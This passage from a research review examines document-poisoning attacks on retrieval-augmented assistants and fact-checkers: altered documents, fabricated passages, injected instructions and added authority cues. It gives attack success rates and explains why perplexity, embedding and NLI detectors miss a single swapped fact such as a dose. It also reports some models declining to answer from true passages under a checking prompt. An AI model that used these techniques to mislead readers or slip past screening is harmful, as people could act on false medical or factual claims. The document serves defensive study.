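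When the attacker controls all three documents, the most damaging attack depends on the verifier. On both models, ATA did the most damage to RAFTS and STEEL, while injected instructions did the most damage to Direct and SAFE. Direct chose the right label only 1.9% of the time when all three documents contained instructions. On the overall average, injected instructions did the least damage because STEEL resists them so well. Without STEEL, average accuracy with all three documents poisoned would be 7.5% under instructions and 9.7% under ATA.

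At full poisoning, ATA lowered accuracy more than fabricated passages did on only one of the two models. Average accuracy on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 9.0% under ATA, 13.9% under FakeGPT and 15.2% under PoisonedRAG. On GPT-5.4 it was 9.5%, 9.3% and 9.1%, respectively.

Exact accuracy also treats every error alike. A verifier that calls a true claim "mostly true" loses as much as one that calls it "false". GPE therefore includes an ordinal score, which numbers the labels from 0 (false) to 4 (true) and gives partial credit for a near miss:

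score = 1 − |correct label − predicted label| / 4

"Mostly true" earns 0.75 for a true claim and "false" earns nothing. A prediction also earns nothing if either label, but not both, is "uncertain". For 355 *subclaims*, the separate factual parts of the claims, GPE records whether the verifier gave each one exactly the right label. These are the averages over the same eight combinations:

| Measure | FakeGPT | PoisonedRAG | ATA | Injected instructions |
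|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal score, one of three replaced | 73.0 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Ordinal score, all three replaced | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Subclaim accuracy, one of three replaced | 52.2% | 47.4% | 41.6% | 58.2% |
| Subclaim accuracy, all three replaced | 23.7% | 22.4% | 24.0% | 19.7% |

ATA is the worst attack on both measures when one document is replaced. When all three are replaced, the ordinal scores are within 1.3 points of each other, and on subclaims ATA is the least harmful of the four attacks.

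The ordinal score also shows what kind of error an alteration tends to cause. RAFTS on GPT-5.4 had the steepest fall in the benchmark at this ratio, from 51.7% to 9.2% with one altered document, but its ordinal score fell only from 82.5 to 61.4. Most of its new verdicts must have been near the right one. RAFTS always argues both sides, and the altered document may have given the weaker side enough material to move the judge towards a middle verdict. A shift from "true" to "half true" might matter little for a claim about a politician's voting record but could be dangerous for one about a dose limit.

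Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences deserve little weight. With 638 claims, the margin of sampling error for a single result is about 3.5 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 30%, and over 2 points when it is near 10%. Averaging eight results narrows the margin, but less than it would if the results were independent, because all eight use the same claims. ATA's advantage with one or two documents replaced is too large and consistent to be sampling error, but its 2.4-point advantage over FakeGPT at full poisoning could be.

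### Why the ATA paper and GPE disagree

In the ATA paper, fabricated passages did more harm than alterations, but in GPE they did less. The studies used different tasks and scoring. The ATA paper's models answered open questions, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong. GPE's verifiers chose one of six labels, so an edit that moved the verdict by a single step counted as a complete success for the attack. This scoring favours attacks that leave most of a document true. Scoring cannot fully explain the difference, because ATA also had the lowest ordinal score when it replaced one document.

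The share of sources the attacker controls also differs. The ATA paper's undefended test used a single malicious source, so it most resembles GPE at full poisoning, where the attacks performed similarly. But if the share alone explained the disagreement, ATA should have overtaken PoisonedRAG in the ATA paper once honest sources were present, as it did in GPE. Instead, PoisonedRAG's lead grew when Wang and colleagues added honest sources, so that fewer than half were malicious, and used no other defence. Its average success rate fell from 83% to 70%, while ATA's fell from 77% to 58%.

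The most likely reason is a change in ATA. The first version chose its edits without a fixed aim, while PoisonedRAG's attacker knew the question. GPE's version edits the facts that decide the verdict on a known claim. In the Tarvexil bulletin, the first version might change the side effect from fainting to nausea, which would not affect the answer to the nurse's question, while GPE's version would change the dose. An attacker who can predict the question thus gains much more from altering a document than one who cannot. However, neither study varied this factor by itself, and the two used different models and documents.

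### When the search step must find the document

GPE gave the evidence directly to the verifiers, so no attack had to get its text into the search results. An attacker who publishes an altered copy has to get it into those results while the genuine document is still in the collection.

The attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a genuine document in the same style, changes one or more facts, and adds the result to the collection as a new document. It then revises the text to match questions that users might plausibly ask and to persuade a language model that sees both versions. The attack falls between alteration and fabrication because the new document takes its subject, tone and structure from a real source but differs from it in far more than the decisive fact.

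The attackers did not know the actual question or the system they were attacking. In each of 1,000 trials per collection, Chen and colleagues added one document and asked a held-out question, which GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, answered from the top five search results. Their published success rates count only the trials in which the search step fetched the attacker's document. Multiplying them by the retrieval rates gives the share of all trials in which the attack worked:

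| Collection | PoisonedRAG | Injected instructions | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | 39.2% | 23.2% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | 83.3% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| News events | 54.3% | 26.6% | 74.8% |

On the news events, all three attacks reached the top five in at least 98% of trials, so the differences between them come almost entirely from how the model used the text. PoisonedRAG was at a disadvantage because it did not have the actual question.

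On the biomedical collection, a version of MIRAGE without the steps that improve retrieval and persuasion succeeded in only 24.1% of trials, fewer than PoisonedRAG. Keeping the style of a real document therefore does not explain MIRAGE's lead. Most of the full attack's improvement over this version came from revising the text with feedback from other models. The attack also weakened, succeeding in 16% to 19% of trials, when a single document had to mislead the system about any of the facts in its source instead of one chosen fact.

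More genuine evidence weakened the effect of MIRAGE's document but did not remove it. When the system read 20 biomedical documents instead of five, MIRAGE's document was among them in 95% of trials, up from 76%. When it was included, it misled the model 63% of the time, down from 78%.

Verifiers that split claims into parts create a further obstacle for attackers, because they search for each part separately. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A fabricated passage can assert that the letter existed, but a separate search for who first published the story will show that it came from a satirical website.

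Fact2Fiction, a fabricating attack, adapts to this by dividing the claim into questions as the verifier would, planning consistent false answers, and writing passages for each one. It also reads the verifier's published explanation of its original verdict and aims most of the passages at the points that verdict relied on. He and colleagues tested it on claims that the verifiers had judged correctly before the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it fully reversed the verdict, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

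Attackers added passages equal to 1% of the evidence on each claim, or about eight passages on average. Against DEFAME, a verifier that plans its checks as it goes, Fact2Fiction succeeded on 42.4% of claims, PoisonedRAG on 33.5% and injected instructions on 19.3%. Against InFact, which writes out explicit sub-questions, the figures were 46.0%, 35.8% and 16.1%. Splitting claims gave some protection against passages aimed only at the whole claim. With eight times as many passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57.4% of claims against a simple verifier that did not split them, but 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact. Fact2Fiction reached 63.6% against DEFAME and 59.9% against InFact.

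He and colleagues did not test altered documents. An attacker who alters the fact that decides a sub-question would not need to write a separate passage for it, because the genuine document already belongs in that sub-question's search results. GPE has three pieces of evidence per claim, so it cannot show whether one altered document could outweigh hundreds of genuine ones in a verifier like DEFAME.

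## Experiments on how models answer from altered text

The comparisons of attacks show how often altered documents mislead a system, but not why a model accepts one false value and rejects another. To study why, some researchers skip the search step, give a model a text they have altered, and vary one condition at a time.

### One, two or three altered passages

Fasolino tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on general-knowledge questions. Each question came with three passages, drawn from the FEVER collection and from ten longer passages that Fasolino wrote because many FEVER sentences were too short to contain an answer.

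The experiment then used simple rules to try to alter one, two or all three passages. An entity swap changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid, a number swap changed 13,000 miles to 3,000, and an inserted negation reversed the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th President. These attempts produced 1,323 answers, and four control conditions of 147 runs each brought the total to 1,911.

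Fasolino took the questions that the model answered correctly from genuine passages and counted how many it no longer answered correctly after the alteration. The other two percentages in the table cover all runs.

| Passages actually altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | Altered value repeated | Model declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| One | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
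| Two | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

A lost answer is often a refusal rather than a false statement, but a refusal doesn't mean that the model rejected the altered text. Of the answers that repeated an altered value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the value and then stating that the information was insufficient. A nurse who read "the bulletin gives 60 mg, but there is not enough information" might still remember the 60 mg figure.

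The model repeated a swapped name in 15.2% of runs, a swapped number in another 15.2% and an inserted negation in 1.1%. These averages include runs in which the rule changed nothing. When two passages were false, the shares were 38% for names, 32% for numbers and 3% for negations. The figure for negations is a lower bound because the scoring counted only answers with an explicit negative word.

Models repeated false information less often when all three passages were false. About half of those 105 runs used negations, which explains part of the fall, but the repetition rate also dropped from 38% to 14% for entity swaps alone. Fasolino suggests that refusals replaced false answers.

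### Edits requested and edits made

In 418 of the 1,323 attempts, the text contained nothing the rule could alter, such as a number to swap, so the model read genuine text. When Fasolino requested three altered passages, negation changed all three in 37% of attempts, entity swaps in 29% and number swaps in 6%. Grouping the answers by the number of edits requested would therefore have made every rule look weaker than it was, number swaps most of all. Because the model usually received fewer false numbers than requested, a reader might have wrongly concluded that it resists them.

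In the first version of the paper, the program mistakenly altered at least one passage every time, so the results labelled as free of attack included an attack. In those results, 14 answers changed from right to wrong and one changed from wrong to right. In the corrected version, the model answered 147 times with each of two identical prompts and was right 115 times with one and 114 times with the other.

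Fasolino also withdrew an earlier ranking of the three rules. Entity swaps now eliminate 40.1% of the correct answers, number swaps 37.4% and negations 26.6%, but the differences are within the margin of error.

Counting the edits actually made also has a drawback, because the runs with three altered passages come only from questions whose passages all contained something to swap. Part of the rise from 36% to 72% may therefore reflect different questions. The study used 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rules could also leave contradictions, as when the model reported that the Eiffel Tower was in "Madrid, Germany". An attacker with a better editing tool would avoid these, and a larger model might respond differently whether or not the text contained contradictions.

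### The instruction to answer only from the text

The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages and 77.6% with genuine passages. The search step had missed the relevant text for some questions. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions correctly without passages.

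The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and it followed them completely. Fasolino concludes that the altered text did not have to override the model's prior knowledge, because the instruction had already excluded that knowledge. The instruction probably accounts for much of the damage. However, Fasolino never tested altered passages while allowing the model to use other knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how many wrong answers this would have prevented.

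*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) varied the instruction while keeping the question and the passage the same. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,629 questions about news events. Of its false passages, 96.8% were fabricated rather than altered, so the results are evidence about instructions more than about alterations.

One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge to give the answer it considered correct. Another told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from the passage or decline. On events from before the models' training ended, the checking prompt raised the rate of planted false answers from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. It also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

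A model could decline to answer from a true passage and repeat the error in a false one, both on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini correctly named the America First Caucus under the permissive prompt, whether the passage was true or false. Under the checking prompt, it declined to answer from the true passage and repeated "Freedom First Caucus" from the false one.

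A third prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 recent questions, this prompt raised the share of false answers in all five models tested, and the prompt that asked for a check lowered it again by varying amounts. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to cause more false answers, although the prompts also differed in other wording. Fasolino's instruction gave the passages absolute priority.

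### Changes small enough to believe

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models' acceptance of an altered answer depends on the size of the change. They used 1,294 questions and six models of the time, and changed the answers inside genuine texts to varying degrees. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made slight, significant or comical changes to names.

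One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference text gave 30 mg. GPT-4o incorrectly answered 20 mg when it was given no text.

| Dose in the text | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (genuine) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model accepted both the genuine correction and the dangerous alteration, but gave its own answer when the text seemed too far from it. Changing the Tarvexil limit from 40 to 60 mg multiplies it by 1.5, as does changing 30 to 45. GPT-4o treated names similarly, accepting "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejecting "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

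Across the whole collection, models followed the text less often the further its value was from their own answer. Models also differed greatly in how often they did this. When the model's own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

This resistance gives little protection against a careful attacker, because most of the values that models reject would also fail a simple plausibility check. *When to Trust Context* (2025) similarly grades alterations from subtle to blatant. For a village census held in 2006, the moderate alteration is 1966 and the blatant one is 2106. A reader who knows nothing about the village can reject 2106 because it is in the future, but 1966 is a possible date.

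### Facts the model already knows

A model can check a false value against its own knowledge only if it knows something about the subject. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer before it saw any text. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the rate at which the model followed the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier research on a related influence, how prominent a person or place is in the training data.

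Lai and Huang found a much larger difference between old and recent events. Under the permissive prompt, o4-mini gave the planted answer to 33.9% of questions about events from before its training ended and to 80.5% of questions about later events. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 42.7% and 92.0%. Without a passage, the models could answer at most a tenth of the questions about later events. People build retrieval systems to supply this kind of recent fact, such as a new dose limit or last quarter's revenue.

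However, a model can answer wrongly even when it knows the right answer. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked six models whether various medical treatments work. Twenty-two questions were about COVID-19 and 27 were about other conditions, and some of these asked about home remedies such as duct tape for warts. Each model read one document at a time. Some were genuine helpful documents whose factual claims a language model had reversed, so they resemble altered documents but usually contain more than one change. A language model wrote others from scratch to support the wrong answer. The table gives the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions.

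| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Genuine and helpful | 95.3% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Genuine with facts reversed | 78.8% | 34.5% | 82.9% | 37.1% |
| Written from scratch | 19.2% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 2.6% |

Without a document, GPT-4.1 did about equally well on the COVID-19 questions and the others. After reading a document with reversed facts, it still answered most of the COVID-19 questions correctly but got about two thirds of the others wrong. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard to resist misinformation about COVID-19. The documents may also have contributed to the difference, since those on COVID-19 came from news sites and the others from the general web. With so few questions, a handful of unusual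 ones could also have affected the results.

Passages written from scratch did more harm than reversed documents in both sets. GPE's result with one poisoned document out of three was the opposite, with alterations reducing accuracy to 28.3%, lower than either kind of fabricated passage did. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that text written from scratch can be fluent and confident throughout. A reversed document may also retain details that favour the truth, whereas GPE's alterations targeted the facts that decided a known claim.

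The wording of the question affected some models' accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, read the reversed documents on general health and answered 57.7% of the questions correctly when the user's wording leaned towards the truth. It answered 29.2% correctly when the user assumed the opposite, for example by citing a doctor who recommended an ineffective treatment. GPT-4.1's accuracy varied much less, from 39.7% to 34.9%.

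### Documents that look official

An altered bulletin keeps the regulator's name, which may make a model more likely to accept the false dose. To isolate this effect, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used fictional people, buildings and organisations that no model could already know about. A model received two tables that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two values. Both were equally plausible, and the researchers changed most numbers by no more than 20%.

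They measured the influence of a source by the change in probability when the tables carried source names:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A positive number means that naming the sources favoured answer A. All 13 open-weight models preferred a value with a named source to one without. When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first. Most models chose one of the values even when they could reply that the question had no answer.

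Models tended to switch to a less credible source's value if that source repeated it. Several ordinary web pages with the true limit might therefore outweigh an altered Tarvexil bulletin, but an attacker could also repeat the false limit elsewhere.

AuthChain, an attack described in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), adds signs of authority to text. Its main version uses a fabricated passage, but one experiment in the paper used altered documents. The researchers selected 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without help and replaced the correct answers in genuine documents with false ones. They then made a second set of the altered documents, adding an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date.

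When half of the supplied documents were genuine, the plain alterations succeeded in an average of 32.2% of trials across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the endorsed versions in 60.9%. When three quarters were genuine, the averages calculated from the published results were 9.0% and 45.3%. The larger share of genuine documents thus reduced the success rate of plain alterations by about 72%, but that of endorsed ones by only about 26%.

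Authority may not explain the whole difference. The program that wrote the endorsements was given the question and the false answer, so the endorsements repeated that answer and were more relevant to the question. The recent date could also have made the older documents seem out of date. Still, a regulator's bulletin already has an institution's name and a date, so an attacker who alters it would not need to add either.

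Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises a study that Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. One note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

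*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that besides the notes, the 20 models read 140 social media posts containing health myths and a set of short clinical scenarios written for the test. The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models still accepted the false claim in 46.1% of trials with hospital notes, compared with 8.9% for the social media posts and 31.7% overall.

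Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison doesn't show this, because the notes and the posts contained different false claims. The posts included well-known myths, such as the use of rectal garlic, which may have been debunked many times in the models' training data. Advice about cold milk would probably be harder to recognise as false in any format. A fair test of style would put the same claim into a hospital note and a social media post.

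The prompts offer cleaner evidence about authority because the researchers presented the same content with different wording. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted more false claims when the user appealed to authority, for example by claiming to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance to 11.9%. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with over 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

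### Following corrections and resisting alterations

An assistant should accept a genuine new limit and reject an altered one, although both contradict what the model learned in training.

Researchers have often trained models for only one of these aims. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built VitaminC in 2021 to train verifiers to change their verdicts when the evidence changes. If an attacker had typed the higher Toyota Prius sales figure into the article, a verifier that kept its first verdict would have resisted the attack but failed VitaminC's test.

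ClashEval measures both how often models resist false texts and how often they accept correct ones, since a model that ignored every text would score perfectly on the altered ones alone. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o followed the text 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. Yet Claude Opus followed wrong texts about half as often as GPT-4o. A model can therefore get better at resisting false texts without accepting fewer true ones, at least when some of the false values are implausible.

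Increasing resistance to wrong texts further also made the model reject more correct ones. Wu and colleagues tried a correction in which the model answers once with the text and once without it. The method compares the model's confidence in each answer, relative to its usual confidence in that condition, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. Calculations from the published results for GPT-4o indicate that this reduced the share of wrong texts the model followed from 61% to about 21%, but raised the share of correct texts it overrode with its own wrong answer from 4% to about 17%.

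Overall accuracy improved from 61.5% to 75.4%, but this average gives equal weight to cases where only the text is right and cases where only the model is right. If an assistant faced 1,000 such cases, with the text altered in 10 and correct in 990, the correction would prevent about four false answers and cause about 127 new ones at the same rates. It would reduce false answers overall only if the text were wrong in roughly a quarter or more of the cases.

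Lai and Huang seemed to avoid this drawback by warning the models in the prompt that the passage might be misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. On older events, the warning restored 98.9% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the checking prompt and 86.4% of those that o4-mini had lost, while accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. The warning was less effective on recent events, for which the models needed the passage more, and o4-mini still gave the planted answer 75.2% of the time.

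The test also leaves out the hardest case for such a warning, a fact that can change after training, such as a dose limit. A model that correctly learned whom a president nominated in December 2020 will still be right, because that answer is fixed.

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that a fixed degree of reliance on the text cannot suit sources of varying quality, and proposes a way to adjust it continuously. Someone would still have to choose the setting. A hospital would have good reason to set it high for the regulator's bulletins, but the model would then also rely heavily on a bulletin that an attacker had altered.

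## Tests of detectors that look for signs of tampering

Models often repeat false values from the documents they read, so many defences screen the documents first. Their detectors look for traces typical of fabricated passages and injected instructions. The table shows what each kind of detector measures and what happens to the measurement when an attacker changes 40 mg to 60 mg in the Tarvexil bulletin.

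| Sign | What the detector measures | Effect of the changed dose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like wording | Phrases that tell the reading model what to do | None, since the bulletin still contains no command |
| Odd structure | Capital letters, repetition, unusual formatting | None, since one digit replaces another |
| Contradiction within the document | Whether one part of the text conflicts with another | None, unless the bulletin repeats the dose or gives a value that depends on it |
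| Distance in embedding space | How far the text lies from others on the subject | Very small |
| Machine-written style | Word choices typical of a language model | Very small, since the regulator wrote the rest |

Some detectors of unnatural text use *perplexity*, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the bulletin has 50 tokens and the model considers "60" four times less likely than "40". If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by only 2.8%, because the formula averages the surprise over all 50 tokens. In a document of 500 tokens, it would rise by 0.3%. The model might also find "60" the likelier number, in which case perplexity would fall.

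Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, compared the perplexity of genuine and altered passages. In English, genuine passages averaged 11.05 and altered ones 12.14. In Chinese, the averages were 16.67 and 16.74. The differences were this small even though many of the altered passages contained several changes. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), neither perplexity nor clustering reliably separates genuine text from false evidence that a language model writes from scratch, because the two share vocabulary and style.

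Other detectors monitor the model that reads the documents. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that poisoned answers could have lower perplexity than clean ones, so checks that flag uncertain answers can miss them. Their method looks for attention concentrated on a poisoned document. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a search for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, and acknowledges that it becomes less sensitive when few documents are poisoned. Neither method seems well suited to detecting the altered bulletin. A model would probably concentrate on the only passage that answers the nurse's question even if that passage were genuine, and the influential words in a single altered document need not recur in the others.

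### Style detectors and reversed statements

The 2019 paper *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* directly tested whether a style detector can detect changed facts. Researchers reversed two, six or ten statements in each of a set of New York Times articles. A program deleted "not" or "no" in half of the places and inserted one in the other half, so the number of negations stayed the same. In an article on Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing as US education secretary, one deletion reversed the claim that she did not understand school assessment.

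The researchers used Grover, a language model trained on news, as the detector and retrained it on examples of this attack. It classified 53% of the articles correctly when two statements had changed, barely better than guessing, and 65% when six or ten had changed. But its accuracy was 95% when it had to recognise human-written articles to which a machine had added a single sentence. Grover could therefore detect a small amount of machine-written text, but an edit such as deleting a "not" left almost no trace for it to detect.

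In a second test, Grover wrote answers to questions about news articles, and the researchers labelled each answer true or false. The detector separated machine-written answers from human ones with 83% accuracy, but false machine-written answers from true ones with only 71%. Some of that success came from length, and accuracy fell to 62% on short false answers. One volunteer who saw only the same text did slightly worse than the detector. Another, who could consult outside sources, did considerably better, with an F1 score of 0.84 against the detector's 0.71. (F1 combines *recall*, the share of false texts that a detector catches, with *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct.)

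Detectors and language models have both changed greatly since 2019. But where people use AI to edit genuine documents, signs of machine writing are weak evidence of whether a document is true.

### Why embeddings barely register a number or name

An embedding has to represent a whole passage, and the dose is a small part of the Tarvexil bulletin. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on financial questions. One question was who owned more than 15% of a company, and the two possible answers differed only in whether the investor owned 20% or 5%. An embedding that captured the number should place the 20% answer closer to the question.

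On average, the models did so in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, a small model that Giri and colleagues used in their main tests of a detector, scored 50.6% on whole numbers up to 999. Embedding models built on large language models did better with some formats, and the best result was 74.2%, for decimals such as 0.8. Deng and colleagues also embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that differed only in its size. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had a similarity close to 1, whereas the numbers alone were easier to tell apart.

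Changes are harder to detect in longer texts. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, changed one sentence of an English text, for example by negating it or reversing who did what to whom. They checked whether a translation of the original was still closer to the original than to the changed version. Accuracy was 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence had changed in each case. The models recognised negations more reliably than reversed roles or antonyms. But a negation can still have little effect on similarity. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about the availability of grant money left the similarity at 0.98.

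In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) compared the effects of changing a fact and changing the wording. Each of 8,327 test passages came with a near-copy that contained one altered fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style. The average embedding similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites, and the altered copy was closer in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which exaggerated the difference, and Adeola tested only one small embedding model.

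Training on such examples helped, but the altered copy still ranked first in about 71% of cases. The trained model's precision at finding passages with the same content in a large collection also fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports a similar decline for search. The decline may depend on the training method. Oh and Kim (2026), in *REPAIR*, trained search models to distinguish scientific terms that are easy to confuse, which improved the models' results on materials science and biomedical benchmarks. They give the proteins BCL2 and BCL1 as an example of how a single character can make a statement false. However, their benchmarks measured whether a search found relevant texts, not whether it could detect an altered one.

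Even a perfect embedding would not be enough to detect the attack, because it would place the altered bulletin in the same position as a genuine bulletin with a 60 mg limit.

### Five signals in one score

Since each sign may miss some attacks, Giri and colleagues combined several in a detector that sits between the search step and the user. It gives each retrieved document a probability of poisoning based on five signals:

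- **Wording:** phrases that override instructions or announce a contradiction.
- **Structure:** excessive capitals and suspicious repetition.
- **Consistency within the document:** an NLI comparison of its first and second halves.
- **Consistency between documents:** NLI comparisons of each pair of retrieved documents.
- **Outliers:** the distance of a document's embedding from the average of the retrieved set.

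The detector averages these probabilities, giving more weight to documents that are more relevant to the question. The result, P, is one part of the *Trust Index*:

T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

F measures how well the retrieved documents support the model's answer, and C measures how well the documents agree with each other. The system flags a case when T is below 0.5.

P can lower this sum by at most 0.25, so a heavily poisoned set of documents might still pass. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a further factor when P is above 0.70:

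d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

With T = 0.59 and P = 0.90, the factor is 0.733 and the final score is 0.43, low enough to raise an alarm. On a mixture of attacks, this correction increased recall from 13.3% to 40%.

The altered Tarvexil bulletin would probably score well. If the assistant answers "60 mg", the bulletin supports the answer, so F might be 0.95. The other passages concern different subjects and do not disagree, so C might be 0.90. With P at 0.32, the average that Giri and colleagues measured for entity swaps, T would be about 0.87. The largest term in the index would be high because the assistant repeated the false dose accurately.

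### Recall by type of attack

Giri and colleagues' main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They asked 50 questions with a clean collection of documents and the same 50 with a collection in which they had altered 30% of the documents. Each run had 100 samples, of which 15 counted as poisoned. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, generated the answers.

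| Change to the document | Recall | 95% interval | Drop in average Trust Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 100% | 79.6–100% | 0.498 |
| Appended contradiction | 53.3% | 30.1–75.2% | 0.311 |
| Subtle false qualifier | 20.0% | 7.0–45.2% | 0.149 |
| Entity or number swapped in place | 0% | 0–20.4% | 0.053 |

The order fits what the signals measure. An injected instruction triggers the wording rules, and an appended contradiction gives the NLI model two statements to compare, but a swap does neither. The detector raised no alarms in the run with swaps, so its accuracy of 85% was just the share of clean samples.

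With only 15 altered documents, the result is compatible with a true recall of up to about one in five. Two repeat runs detected one swap in 30 attempts, an average recall of 3.3%. They did little to narrow the range because a fixed random seed selected the same samples and the same documents to alter each time. The repeats therefore measured how much the model's answers varied but didn't test the detector on new alterations.

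The design of the test also made swaps especially hard to catch. Each document was one question and its best answer, about 20 to 30 words in total, and each question had one source document. If an attack changed a name in that document, the detector probably had no second statement of the fact to compare it with. A real collection might repeat a fact, such as a dose, in older bulletins, summaries or tables.

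The scoring could have understated recall in two ways. A poisoned sample counted as missed even if the search step never retrieved the altered document, although this was probably rare because each document contained its own question. Automatic swaps may also find nothing to replace, as happened in many of Fasolino's attempts, and any document left unchanged for this reason would have counted as a missed attack.

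### Secure-coding rules: more detections and more false alarms

The 40 secure-programming rules used in another test, which cover subjects such as password storage, were closer to a collection of related documents. Giri and colleagues altered 30% of the rules. On swaps, the detector had a recall of 58.3% but a precision of only 29.2%.

These percentages correspond to 80 samples, 12 of them altered. The detector caught seven of the 12 and wrongly flagged 17 of the 68 clean samples. Its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 85% for a system that called everything clean. The 95% interval for seven out of 12 runs from about 32% to 81%, so even the size of the improvement in recall is uncertain.

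The 17 false alarms may have been partly justified. Tests of other attacks on the same rules produced only two false alarms in total, which suggests that the swaps caused most of the 17. Giri and colleagues explain that a question about one rule can also retrieve an altered rule on a related subject, and the conflict between the two then raises suspicion about the whole set. The set does contain an altered document, but the scoring counts the alarm as false because the question's own source is genuine. Someone would still have to work out which of the conflicting rules was wrong.

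More related documents did not improve detection of every attack. Recall fell from 53.3% to zero on appended contradictions and also fell to zero on subtle qualifiers. Rephrasing an insecure practice as acceptable evidently created no conflict that the NLI model could detect.

### A limit of the design or of the collection

Giri and colleagues attribute the poor result on swaps to the architecture rather than the tuning. They tried 125 combinations of weights without improving on the original ones. Retrieving five documents instead of three made no difference to recall, and neither did changing the embedding model when Llama wrote the answers. However, these checks used a mixture of attacks, so they provide only indirect evidence about swaps.

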